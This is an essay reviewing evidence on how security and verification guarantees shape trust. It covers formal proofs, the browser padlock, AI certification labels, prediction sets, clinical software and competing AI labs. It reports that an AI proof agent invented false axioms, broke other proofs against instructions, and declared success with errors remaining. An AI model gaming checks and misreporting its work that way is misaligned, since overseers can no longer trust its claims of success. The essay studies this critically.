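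A second interview study, *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025), had a broader sample of 30 people who use formal proofs, 21 of them from universities or the public sector. It analysed 29 of the interviews. Thirteen interviewees said they combined proof with testing or other checks, or recommended doing so. The interview script had no question about dropping tests, so the other 16 may still have used them. Eight said connecting verified code to unverified code was a major difficulty, and one said specifications "are harder to understand than the code".

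Both studies support the reply to the 1979 paper, but their samples made that result more likely. Seventeen of the 30 practitioners in the second study had helped to build tools that they used, and the first study recruited partly through Dafny's maintainers. Specialists like these are the most likely to know what a proof leaves out. Interviews also show only what people say they do, and neither study compared teams that used verification with similar teams that did not. De Millo and colleagues were worried about programmers who get the message "VERIFIED" from a machine without having worked on the proof, and hardly any such programmers existed until recently.

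### Proofs written by AI agents

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why formal verification is still limited to specialists. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and about 23 lines of proof for every line of code, and he guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He predicts that AI will make verification mainstream.

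In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system, CryptoProver, on two real libraries. People supplied a set of trusted mathematical facts and the specifications of the functions that other programs call. The AI agent wrote the intermediate specifications and the proofs, and a conventional verifier checked them.

| Library | Time | Cost of using the AI model | What the proof covers |
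|---|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek, which the messaging app Signal uses | 11.4 hours | $466.99 | The results that its main modules compute |
| RustCrypto's chacha20, an encryption library | 15 minutes | $4.14 | The results of its portable version only |

The developers of the first proof reported that it took three people five months. Sun and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, because the 11.4 hours exclude writing the specifications, choosing the order of the proofs and building the system. They also tuned the system on this library, so it may do worse on others.

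The second library has a portable version that runs on any processor and faster vectorized versions that use special instructions to process several pieces of data at once. The proof does not cover the vectorized versions, but libraries of this kind usually switch to them when the processor supports it, so many people who install a "verified" chacha20 would be running unverified code. Sun and colleagues state this limit clearly, but a developer who reads only the label could miss it.

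Large counts of verified functions can mislead in the same way. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign to prove parts of the code that almost every program written in Rust relies on. Automatic tools verified 11,970 of 33,955 functions, about 35%, but most of the verified functions were ordinary ones, for which Rust's compiler already prevents many memory errors. The tools verified only 806 of the roughly 7,500 functions marked "unsafe", where the compiler leaves some of the checking to the programmer. Volunteers and staff verified several hundred more functions by hand.

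Cook and colleagues list the kinds of error their main tool can't detect, including some that arise when parts of a program run at the same time. They also present proofs as an addition to the library's existing tests. As in the Dafny interviews, the people doing the verification seem to know its limits.

#### What an audit found

An earlier version of CryptoProver shows what can go wrong when nobody checks how an agent reached its result. The researchers removed the existing proofs from curve25519-dalek, leaving 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. After 24 runs costing $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the conditions that the verifier checks.

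The researchers then audited the whole library by hand. Eleven of the "proofs" rested on axioms, statements the verifier accepts without proof, that the agent had invented. Ten of these axioms were false for some inputs. One axiom was that any string of bytes correctly encodes any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

These 16 cases are a small share of the total, but a false axiom can undermine every proof that uses it. The agent violated its instructions not to add axioms and not to break other parts of the library. In all 451 rounds of work, it followed a third rule, not to change the specification it was proving, which was the only one that software enforced. Inability was not the main cause, because the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45 when it restarted with an empty memory.

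CryptoProver now has eight automatic checks, which reject new axioms, weakened specifications and other known shortcuts. Sun and colleagues accept that the checks block only the shortcuts they had thought of. In a comparison run without the checks, the same model that had proved curve25519-dalek reported the task as finished with seven errors remaining.

The audit is strong evidence that an agent's claim of success can't replace a check of its assumptions. It doesn't show that people become less careful when they see such a claim, since these researchers went on to audit the work. A company that wanted to publicize the 97.1% figure might have skipped the audit.

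### Who reviews the specifications

Proponents of AI-written proofs argue that people don't need to review them. Sun and colleagues write that, when a machine can check success and software blocks the known shortcuts, "an agent-authored artifact can be accepted without trusting the agent's process". Dafny users skip each other's proofs for the same reason, and the reasoning is sound as long as the automatic checks are complete.

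In their approach, people write the specifications that matter. The agent can write intermediate specifications but can't change the top-level ones, and the verifier accepts the library only if everything fits together. Aktagon Signals gives a similar division, in which agents write code and proofs and only people define what counts as correct. But Sun and colleagues describe writing the requirements as the last major human task, and would like AI to help with that too.

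*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Accord, a system that uses AI to write both the specifications and the proofs for C libraries. Accord proved 259 functions free of memory errors, under stated assumptions. People then judged whether the specifications matched what each library was supposed to do.

This judgment is necessary because a program can be proven to meet a specification that requires too little. Li and colleagues give the example of a function that adds an item to a list. An early specification required only that some list exist afterwards. The function meets that requirement, but so would a function that emptied the list. The specification has to state that the new list is the old one with the item at the front.

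Li and colleagues estimate that the human review took between 10 minutes and 8 hours for each of seven cases. In one case, a specification allowed programs to call certain functions only in a particular order. A reviewer investigated the restriction and found that the library could read memory it should not. The restriction had apparently kept this fault outside the proof, so a team that cancelled the review because the proof had passed would have missed it. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.

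Cheap proofs may make it more tempting to cancel such a review. At $100 an hour, eight hours of review cost $800, more than it cost to verify all of curve25519-dalek with CryptoProver. When a proof took 20 person-years, a day spent reading the specification added little to the total cost. Once a proof costs a few dollars, the review becomes the largest expense, and a manager who takes "verified" to mean safe may cut it to save money.

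## What users believe a security guarantee covers

Specialists who write proofs mostly know what their proofs leave out and keep testing. Ordinary users see only an icon, a phrase or a certificate, and have to guess what it covers. Researchers have asked thousands of people what they think such labels mean, but have much less often observed what people do.

### The browser padlock

In the 1990s, web browsers began to show a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. The encryption protocol, HTTPS, stops eavesdroppers from reading or altering what passes between the user and the site. It also confirms that the user has reached the domain in the address bar, but not that the domain's owner is honest. People can easily acquire and abandon online identities, as Ma, Reynolds and colleagues explain in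 *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, so a fraudster can register a name resembling the tax office's and have a secure connection to his victims.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant and let them choose several answers. About 74% chose "the website is secure", 70% chose a secure connection and 51% thought it was safe to enter data. Only 11% chose a secure connection alone.

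That 11% comes from a strict test, which counts people as mistaken if they ticked both "the website is secure" and "the connection is secure", although they may have meant the same thing by both. The 30% who did not tick "the connection is secure" are clearer evidence of misunderstanding.

Each respondent also saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon, assigned at random. Of those shown the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% of those shown the neutral icon and 50% of those shown no icon. Hesitating was partly reasonable, since at the time a missing padlock usually meant that the connection was not encrypted. But after respondents saw a panel stating that the connection was secure, the share willing to continue rose from about a fifth to 78% among those who had remarked on the missing padlock. A fraudulent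 shop could display the same panel, so even a more exact statement of the guarantee reassured people about something it doesn't cover.

#### Encrypted phishing sites

Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords or card numbers. PhishLabs, a company that fights phishing, found that 25% of them used encryption in the third quarter of 2017 and 49% a year later, according to Engadget's *Half of phishing sites trick you into thinking they're 'secure'* (2018). By early 2019 the share was 58%, according to PhishLabs' *More than half of phishing sites use HTTPS*. The company attributed the rise to free certificates and to the general spread of encryption, which browsers had encouraged by warning users about sites without it.

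Before encryption became common on phishing sites, people who took the padlock as a sign of honesty were wrong about what it guaranteed, but their rule of thumb had some value. Suppose that 75% of honest sites use encryption. If 25% of phishing sites do too, seeing a padlock cuts the odds that a site is fake to a third of what they were. If 75% of phishing sites use it, seeing a padlock doesn't change the odds. Users who behaved exactly as before could therefore be in more danger because more phishing sites used encryption.

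Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would drop the padlock because encryption had become normal and no longer needed a special sign. Users still misunderstood the icon after a 2016 redesign, and Google cited its finding that only 11% of participants understood its precise meaning. It called the misunderstanding harmful because nearly all phishing sites now use HTTPS. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral "tune" icon that September. Researchers writing for RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that their own participants had taken the padlock to mean that a site was "trustworthy" or "genuine".

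#### What people do at a login page

People may pay less attention to the padlock than they say. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Schechter and others in which all participants entered their passwords during simulated online banking tasks, even when the padlock and the HTTPS prefix were missing.

Ma and colleagues ran a field experiment on 266 staff of a university IT department, who did not know about it. The staff received an email telling them to log in or lose access to the campus network. It linked to a copy of the university's login page, and the researchers randomly varied whether the link and page used encryption. After they removed people who had evidently seen through the exercise, the results were:

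| | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 122 | 125 |
| Emails recorded as opened | 75 | 65 |
| People who visited the fake page | 45 | 47 |
| People who entered a password | 25 | 32 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that 72% of people who opened the email visited the encrypted page, compared with 60% for the unencrypted one, but note that the difference is not statistically significant. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because they detected opened emails through an image that some email programs may not have loaded. As a share of all emails sent, visits were almost equal, at 38% and 37%.

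A larger share of recipients entered a password with encryption (26% of emails sent, against 20% without), but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The study is too small to rule out a real effect, and the public might respond more strongly than IT staff. Six of the ten victims who explained why they entered their passwords said the page looked legitimate.

### Claims about verified software

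Password managers store a user's passwords in an encrypted vault and generate new ones. Researchers have formally verified the part that generates passwords, but that proof doesn't cover the vault or anything else. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) examines how the public interprets claims of formal verification.

In the first study, ten people saw a version of a real password manager with a green icon beside the features that developers could verify. Six correctly named the generator and the storage as verified. Three thought the whole product was verified, one of them because the icon appeared in several places. The sample is too small to estimate how common this mistake is, but a row of icons could easily cause it.

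In the main study, 200 people rated what would make them more willing to use a password manager. The researchers avoided the term "formal verification" and described the product as "mathematically correct", with features as trustworthy as a mathematical proof. Some of the results were:

| Feature | Share who said it would make them more willing |
|---|---|
| Easy for beginners | 87% |
| Mathematically correct | 86.5% |
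| Made by a familiar, trustworthy company | 81.5% |
| Certified by the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| Inexpensive | 69% |

The researchers invented the certifying group to see whether people would approve of anything that sounded good, and most did. The 86.5% is therefore weak evidence that proofs attract users. The study also had no group that rated the same product without the claim.

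In explaining their answers, over half of the participants mentioned security, and one expected stronger passwords. A proof can establish properties like these, but the phrase "mathematically correct" doesn't specify which properties the developers proved. When the researchers described possible failures, 96% said they would stop using a product that exposed the vault, a failure that a proof about the password generator does nothing to prevent.

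Carreira (2026) concludes in her thesis proposal, *The Limits of Education in Driving Adoption of Security Technologies*, that the phrase makes people more willing to use a product and inflates what they expect of it. The study supports the claim about expectations better than the claim about willingness.

The proposal also describes an experiment with 14 master's students who were learning to write verified programs in Dafny. One student scored zero without help and almost full marks with ChatGPT, but had little confidence in the solution. This student was underconfident, but someone who saw only the finished program could not have known that its author didn't understand it.

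### What explanation improves

A related study tested explanations of trusted execution environments on 966 people. These environments are protected areas of a processor that keep data safe even if the rest of the computer is compromised. Participants read a scenario in which medical researchers or a smart-home company would collect their data, along with one of several explanations of the protection, and then answered true-or-false questions.

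In the first of the study's two surveys, participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about what the hardware protects against, but only 71.5% of questions about what it doesn't protect against. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so if everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 73% knew the answer to a typical question about the protection and 43% knew the answer to one about its limits.

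Plain language that named specific attacks helped people understand the protection. Adding a list of frequently asked questions also helped, but it sometimes made people's answers about the limits worse. An explanation can therefore improve people's understanding of a guarantee while making them more likely to overestimate what it covers.

In this study, people who read the clearer explanations understood the protection better than those who read the others, but were about as willing to share their data. Across the versions in the first survey, 20% to 22% were definitely willing and 50% to 56% were "maybe willing". One reason may be that the hardware doesn't stop the organisation from keeping data for a long time or its staff from misusing it, which many participants asked about.

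Carreira has since planned a study comparing four messages about verified software. The shortest mentions only that the software is verified, and the longest also lists what the proof leaves out. The products include a password manager and an AI financial assistant. The study will count two mistakes separately: extending a guarantee to unverified parts of the product, and extending it to threats the proven property doesn't address. Most misreadings of the padlock are of the second type.

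### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person. Analysts usually achieve it by adding random noise. A procedure satisfies it if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *R*,

Pr(the result from *D* is in *R*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the result from *D*′ is in *R*) + δ.

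Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

The guarantee for a user depends on who adds the noise. In the *local* model, each person's device adds it before sending anything, as in Apple's system. In the *central* model, an organisation collects the exact data and adds noise to what it publishes, as the US Census Bureau does. In a typical system, the protection is as follows:

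| Who might learn a person's data | Local model | Central model |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of published charts | Protected | Protected |
| Hackers, police with a court order, the organisation's analysts | Protected | Not protected |

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy and found that most did not make clear which model of it they referred to. They condensed these into six short descriptions and showed each to a different group of people imagining they had been asked for their salary or medical records. A seventh group read nothing about privacy protection.

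The description that promised "almost no risk" multiplied the odds of believing that hackers could not get the data by about 2.6, but that belief is true only in the local model, not the central one. None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share, though with about 170 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

People do respond to risk when they understand it. In a separate survey, Cummings and colleagues told some people who worried about hackers that there was no risk of a hack. Their odds of agreeing to share were about three times those of people told the risk was higher than that of a bank account breach. In an earlier study by Xiong and others, differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive data, but the researchers had excluded participants who did not understand it.

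Cummings and colleagues suggest a short description often addresses a threat the reader doesn't care about, since no single threat worried much more than 60% of people. This would also explain the results for trusted hardware. A mistaken belief about a guarantee does harm only if it changes a decision, and in both studies the description people read affected their beliefs more than their stated willingness to share.

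### Paid to run an unknown program

The surveys of password managers, trusted hardware and differential privacy recorded only what people said. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) observed real risk-taking in *It's All About The Benjamins*. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to download a program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but participants had no way to know that. The researchers raised the payment each week and let each person take part only once.

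| Payment | People who viewed the job | Ran the program |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 43% |

For half of the downloads, the program requested administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows show a warning. The warning had no detectable effect. Only 17 of the 965 people who ran the program were seen doing so inside a virtual machine, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

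In the study, more people who understood the risks ran the program as the payment rose, which looks like a trade of safety for money. But participants had also clicked through a consent form for university research, so some may have trusted the university and seen little danger.

The program also sent back a list of everything else running on the computer, so the researchers could look for antivirus software and malware. Comparing infections on computers with and without antivirus software can't show whether the software makes people take more risks. Some people may install it because of an earlier infection, and people who often download files may be more likely both to buy it and to need it.

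An experiment could separate these explanations by giving antivirus software to randomly chosen people and then offering everyone the same job for different amounts of pay. If people with the software accepted 10 cents while the others wanted at least 50, the 40-cent difference would measure how much risk the protection had led them to accept.

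## Certified AI components and the people who work with them

An AI system can pass an audit, carry a certificate or come with a mathematical guarantee, and its users then decide how much of its output to check. To test whether the guarantee makes them take more risk elsewhere, researchers would have to give two groups the same system, tell only one group about the guarantee, and measure how carefully each group handles hazards the guarantee doesn't cover. Researchers do not seem to have published such an experiment. The nearest studies measure how labels affect trust, how people use predictions that carry a statistical guarantee, and what clinicians do when diagnostic software is wrong.

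### What a certificate for an AI system covers

Fresz, Brajovic and Huber conclude from two studies that AI certification will mainly assess how developers built a system. Formal verification can help, but it is not enough to certify AI as a whole. A certificate based on the development process would resemble certification to the workplace safety standard OHSAS 18001, which required good procedures but not a low injury rate.

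A change too small for a person to see can alter a classifier's answer about an image. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a particular image, no change below a stated size will do so. The certificate can be valid even when the answer is wrong. For example, a classifier could label a photograph of a melanoma as harmless, with a valid certificate that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2% would not alter that label.

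Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attackers can also obtain certificates and use them to guide their attacks. An image that someone has already tampered with can have a certificate, so certificates do not help users tell clean images from altered ones. Cullen and colleagues warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness could create security risks. That seems plausible, given how many people took the browser padlock to mean that a site was safe.

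A component can also do its job accurately and still cause harm. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a program that used patients' past health spending to estimate how ill they were, then selected those at high risk for extra care. Black patients in the US spend less than others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but didn't notice that using spending as the measure introduced it. An auditor could truthfully have certified that such a program predicted spending well.

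### Labels that say an AI is trustworthy

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI for each use and how willing they would be to use it. After learning about an existing certification label, they rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label.

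| Use of AI | Trust without label | Trust with label | Willingness to use without label | Willingness to use with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label has 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" includes keeping the service running, and interviewees noticed that the label did not cover how often the AI is right. Yet 71% of those surveyed said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label. Someone thinking of medical diagnosis would therefore be more likely to accept a diagnosis because the company has good data protection. Some interviewees said that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

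The same people gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, before and after seeing the label, so they could easily guess what the researchers expected. The first experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by showing the label to only one of two groups. Its 128 participants were recruited through social media and mostly lived in Germany. In this and two further experiments, the label raised trust and the intention to use the AI, and more so when it listed the principles behind it.

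Labels don't always have this effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered online study, found that seals generally left trust unchanged, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood these least. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mentions a theory that labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. The Swiss ratings fit this theory, since trust rose more where it started near 50, but ratings that start high also have less room to rise.

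In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read the "trustworthy" version saw the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but the label did not significantly affect their judgments of specific scenarios.

#### The closest experiment

One experiment came close to a direct test. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of it by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestation, and the researchers varied how reliable the AI was and whether it was certified. Before using it, people trusted the certified AI more (3.53 against 3.19 on the researchers' scale) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, these differences faded, and trust and vigilance depended mainly on how well the AI had performed.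 People were more disappointed when a certified AI performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this lowered their trust.

Risk compensation or complacency would predict this drop in vigilance, but it was only about 5% and did not last. Such a drop may matter more when people rarely learn whether the AI was right. A radiologist may not hear for years that she missed a tumor, so her first impression of the software could persist.

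OwnYourAI also reports that certification helped people follow correct advice more often, especially when the AI was unreliable, and counts this as better judgment. But people who had stopped questioning the AI would also follow correct advice more often. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often people followed wrong advice, which the summary does not report. The experiment also did not measure what people did about hazards outside the certified task.

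A small increase in trust can change behavior when people are close to indifferent about checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who relies too much on an AI because they believe it succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. Suppose an undetected error wastes an hour and a thorough check takes 20 minutes. With a 35% chance of error, a worker who skips the check loses 21 minutes on average, so checking is slightly better. A worker who thinks the chance is 30% expects to lose only 18 minutes and skips the check.

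The worker loses one minute on average when he makes a mistake. The mistake is much more serious if a patient bears the consequences, because the worker still considers only his own time.

Labels may also make people more careful elsewhere. In experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, participants trusted unlabelled AI systems less after seeing a labelled one. A guarantee may therefore make people notice what the uncovered part lacks, if they see that part as a separate product. If they see one product with a single label, they may assume the guarantee covers all of it, as some users of the partly verified password manager did. Nobody seems to have compared these two arrangements for an AI system.

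### Predictions with a coverage guarantee

Some AI guarantees are statistical. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, for example the three most likely diagnoses for a skin lesion. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with any classifier. To get a 90% guarantee from 99 test cases with known answers, an analyst does the following:

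1. For each test case, she records the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
2. She ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cutoff.
3. For each new case, she lists every answer whose probability is at least the cutoff.

The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the test cases, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the top 90, in which case the list includes its right answer. This holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces longer lists.

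The guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 80% of a clinic's cases are easy and the lists for those cases include the right answer 95% of the time, while the lists for the other 20% include it only 70% of the time. The average is 90%, but a doctor looking at a hard case would be wrong to rely on that figure.

People's response to the guarantee can also make it false. If doctors handle easy cases themselves and save the software for difficult ones, the software's cases no longer come from the same source. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases, the lists would include the right answer only 82.5% of the time, so a doctor who never looked beyond them could be right no more often than that.

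In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a large online experiment in which people labelled images with help from an AI. The AI showed either a prediction set, its single best guess, or a fixed number of its best guesses. On easy images, prediction sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. But on images unlike those the guarantee covers, they gave people some advantage, especially when the sets were short.

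This is mildly reassuring, since the sets still helped when their guarantee no longer applied. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of the guarantee, because the length of a prediction set also shows how uncertain the model is. Cresswell and colleagues compared such sets with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). People were more accurate with the sets of varying length, so the length itself evidently helped. Neither experiment shows whether people who hear "90% guaranteed" check less than people who see the same list without the guarantee.

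### Clinicians and diagnostic software

Radiologists have used approved diagnostic software for decades. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such program for use as a second look after the radiologist had read the image unaided.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared readings by 271 American radiologists. They detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software detected a significantly lower share of cancers when using it.

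A radiologist who concentrates on the marked areas and looks less carefully at the rest of the image would produce this result. That would be outside the device's approved use, because the approval assumed the radiologist would read the full image first. But screening records do not include where a radiologist looked or in what order. Clinics that bought the software may also have differed from those that did not. Comparing the same radiologists with and without the software reduces this problem but does not remove it, because they may have used the software at clinics with different patients.

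Software can also affect how people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost practice at searching unaided or come to expect a prompt. The study had no randomised comparison group, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain part of the fall.

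Laboratory tasks show the effect of wrong advice more directly. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI lowered accuracy from a baseline of 51.0% to 43.9% in a professional dermatology task, and from 51.2% to 34.0% in an art task for non-experts. Participants who started with the right answer kept it despite wrong AI advice 85% of the time on average in the dermatology task and 67% in the art task. The dermatologists' training may have protected them, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to prove it.

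In the art task, the people who best resisted misleading advice also did worse when the AI was right. Some of them probably distrusted the AI in general. Training people to be suspicious of AI could therefore reduce both the harm from its errors and its benefit, so researchers need to measure both.

None of these studies varied whether the aid was approved. Radiologists who look less carefully at unmarked areas might do the same with an unapproved program that had worked well for years, and the students in the experiment described earlier followed wrong prescribing alerts without a certificate to reassure them. The evidence suggests that people check less when they work with a usually reliable aid, but it does not show how much a formal guarantee adds to that effect.

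### A verified dosing controller

Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that adjusts infusions, and the system's developers have proved that its controller never gives more than a set dose per kilogram of body weight and never gives a drug on the patient's allergy list. The proof assumes that the recorded weight is correct and the allergy list is complete.

A patient who weighs 70 kg weighs 154 pounds. If a nurse types 154 into a field for kilograms, the controller may give 2.2 times the intended maximum without violating the theorem. If nobody asked the patient about allergies, the list is empty, and every drug satisfies the second property.

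Before the controller arrived, staff caught most such mistakes because they worked out doses themselves and noticed odd ones. The table gives invented but possible figures per 100,000 doses. Harm from wrong entries is the number of wrong entries multiplied by the share that staff miss.

| Situation | Wrong weight or allergy entries | Share that staff catch | Patients harmed by wrong entries | Patients harmed by dosing mistakes | Total harmed |
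|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 100 | 90% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Controller, staff behave as before | 100 | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nurses question odd doses less often | 100 | 80% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Staff also copy old weights instead of weighing patients | 150 | 80% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The hospital also drops a pharmacist's review | 150 | 60% | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The controller can prevent 80% of the original harm, and by the break-even formula the remaining danger would have to rise fivefold to cancel that benefit. Here, several moderate changes produce a sixfold rise because their effects multiply. For example, when staff go from catching 90% of wrong entries to catching 80%, the share they miss doubles. A very effective safeguard is therefore easy to damage, and its failures are too rare for staff to notice the decline.

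The changes have different causes. Nurses who question doses less have become inattentive. Staff who copy old weights may be in a hurry, or they may misread the proof and think that the controller checks the weight. The hospital that drops the review has made a budget decision. Each step resembles something people in hospitals have done with other devices, but the sequence as a whole is a prediction.

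The developers could reduce the danger by making the controller reject any weight more than a day old. Busy staff might then retype the old weight with a new date, much as nurses scanned copies of patients' wristbands. A bed with a built-in scale that sends the weight directly would remove the reason to do this, though the scale could be faulty. The proposal for guaranteed safe AI likewise includes monitors that check a proof's assumptions during use.

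The hospital could also measure the erosion by reweighing one patient in fifty and rechecking their allergies, starting several months before it installed the controller. A rise in wrong entries afterwards would be a warning long before anyone was hurt, and hospitals that installed the controller later could serve as a comparison. If AI-written proofs make such controllers cheap, hospitals will have many more chances to take these measurements.

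### Developers who compete

AI developers can also respond to better safety methods by taking larger risks. Trager, Dafoe, Emery-Xu and colleagues have studied models in which several firms compete. A firm that uses a better safety method to lower its risk falls behind if its rivals use the method to build more capable systems, so each firm has a reason to do the same. As a result, more safety work could raise the danger before lowering it, which Guest and colleagues (2023) call "the dangerous valley problem".

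In a version of the single-developer model with two laboratories, each gains from its own capabilities, but a catastrophe caused by either harms both. Each chooses the same level of capabilities as it would alone, because the other's risk multiplies its expected payoff by a constant. The chance that neither causes a catastrophe is therefore the square of the single developer's chance. With the earlier numbers, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 lowers this chance from 37% to 22%, compared with a fall from 61% to 47% for a single developer.

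Direct rivalry makes things worse. Suppose that *n* laboratories compete for a prize of fixed value and each wins a share in proportion to its capabilities. If *T* is everyone's capabilities together and *S* is the amount of safety work, laboratory *i* chooses *C*ᵢ to maximise

exp(−*T*/*S*) × *C*ᵢ/*T*.

A small increase in *C*ᵢ raises the laboratory's share by a proportion 1/*C*ᵢ − 1/*T* and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S*. The laboratory stops when the two are equal. If all the laboratories are alike, *C*ᵢ is *T*/*n*, and this gives

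*T* = (*n* − 1)*S*.

The probability of survival is then exp(−(*n* − 1)), which does not depend on *S* at all:

| Competing laboratories | Total capabilities | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As little as possible | Close to 1 |
| 2 | *S* | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2*S* | 0.14 |
| 4 | 3*S* | 0.05 |

In this model, capabilities are valuable only for winning, so a laboratory without rivals would take almost no risk. If two rivals both halved their capabilities, they would keep the same shares of the prize and raise their chance of survival from 37% to 61%, but neither will do so alone. An enforced limit on capabilities would also make safety work valuable again, as a ceiling did for the single developer. Real competition is less extreme, since capable systems are useful in themselves and a laboratory that causes a disaster may suffer more than its rivals.

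Safety work by outsiders can also lead a laboratory to do less of its own, which economists call crowding out. This would raise the risk even if the laboratory built exactly the system it had planned.

#### Safety research that makes developers more cautious

The main reply to these models is that safety research does more than make a system less dangerous. Testers who look for dangerous behavior may find that a system is riskier than its developer thought, and the developer may then delay it.

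Such research can also make it less likely that one unusually optimistic laboratory releases a dangerous system. Suppose five laboratories independently judge whether such a system is safe enough to release. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If better tests cut each laboratory's chance of error to 2%, the chance falls to about 10%. The gain is smaller if they all rely on the same flawed test, because they will then make the same mistakes.

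Whether better information makes a laboratory more careful also depends on what it believed before. A laboratory that has overestimated the danger will speed up when it sees accurate results, and that can be the right decision. A laboratory makes a mistake when it passes a test that covers a few dangers and treats the result as evidence about the rest.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may be a case of compensation. In this training method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. It makes models more reliable, so it may have made some laboratories willing to release more capable ones than they otherwise would have. But it also made the models more useful and easier to sell, which would have encouraged release even if nobody had considered safety. Internal records of release decisions could help separate these motives, particularly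 if they showed that a laboratory had cited the method as a reason to raise a limit or cancel a test. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed tests whose isolation had failed, but such failures count as compensation only if documents show that staff relaxed other precautions because they trusted the isolation.
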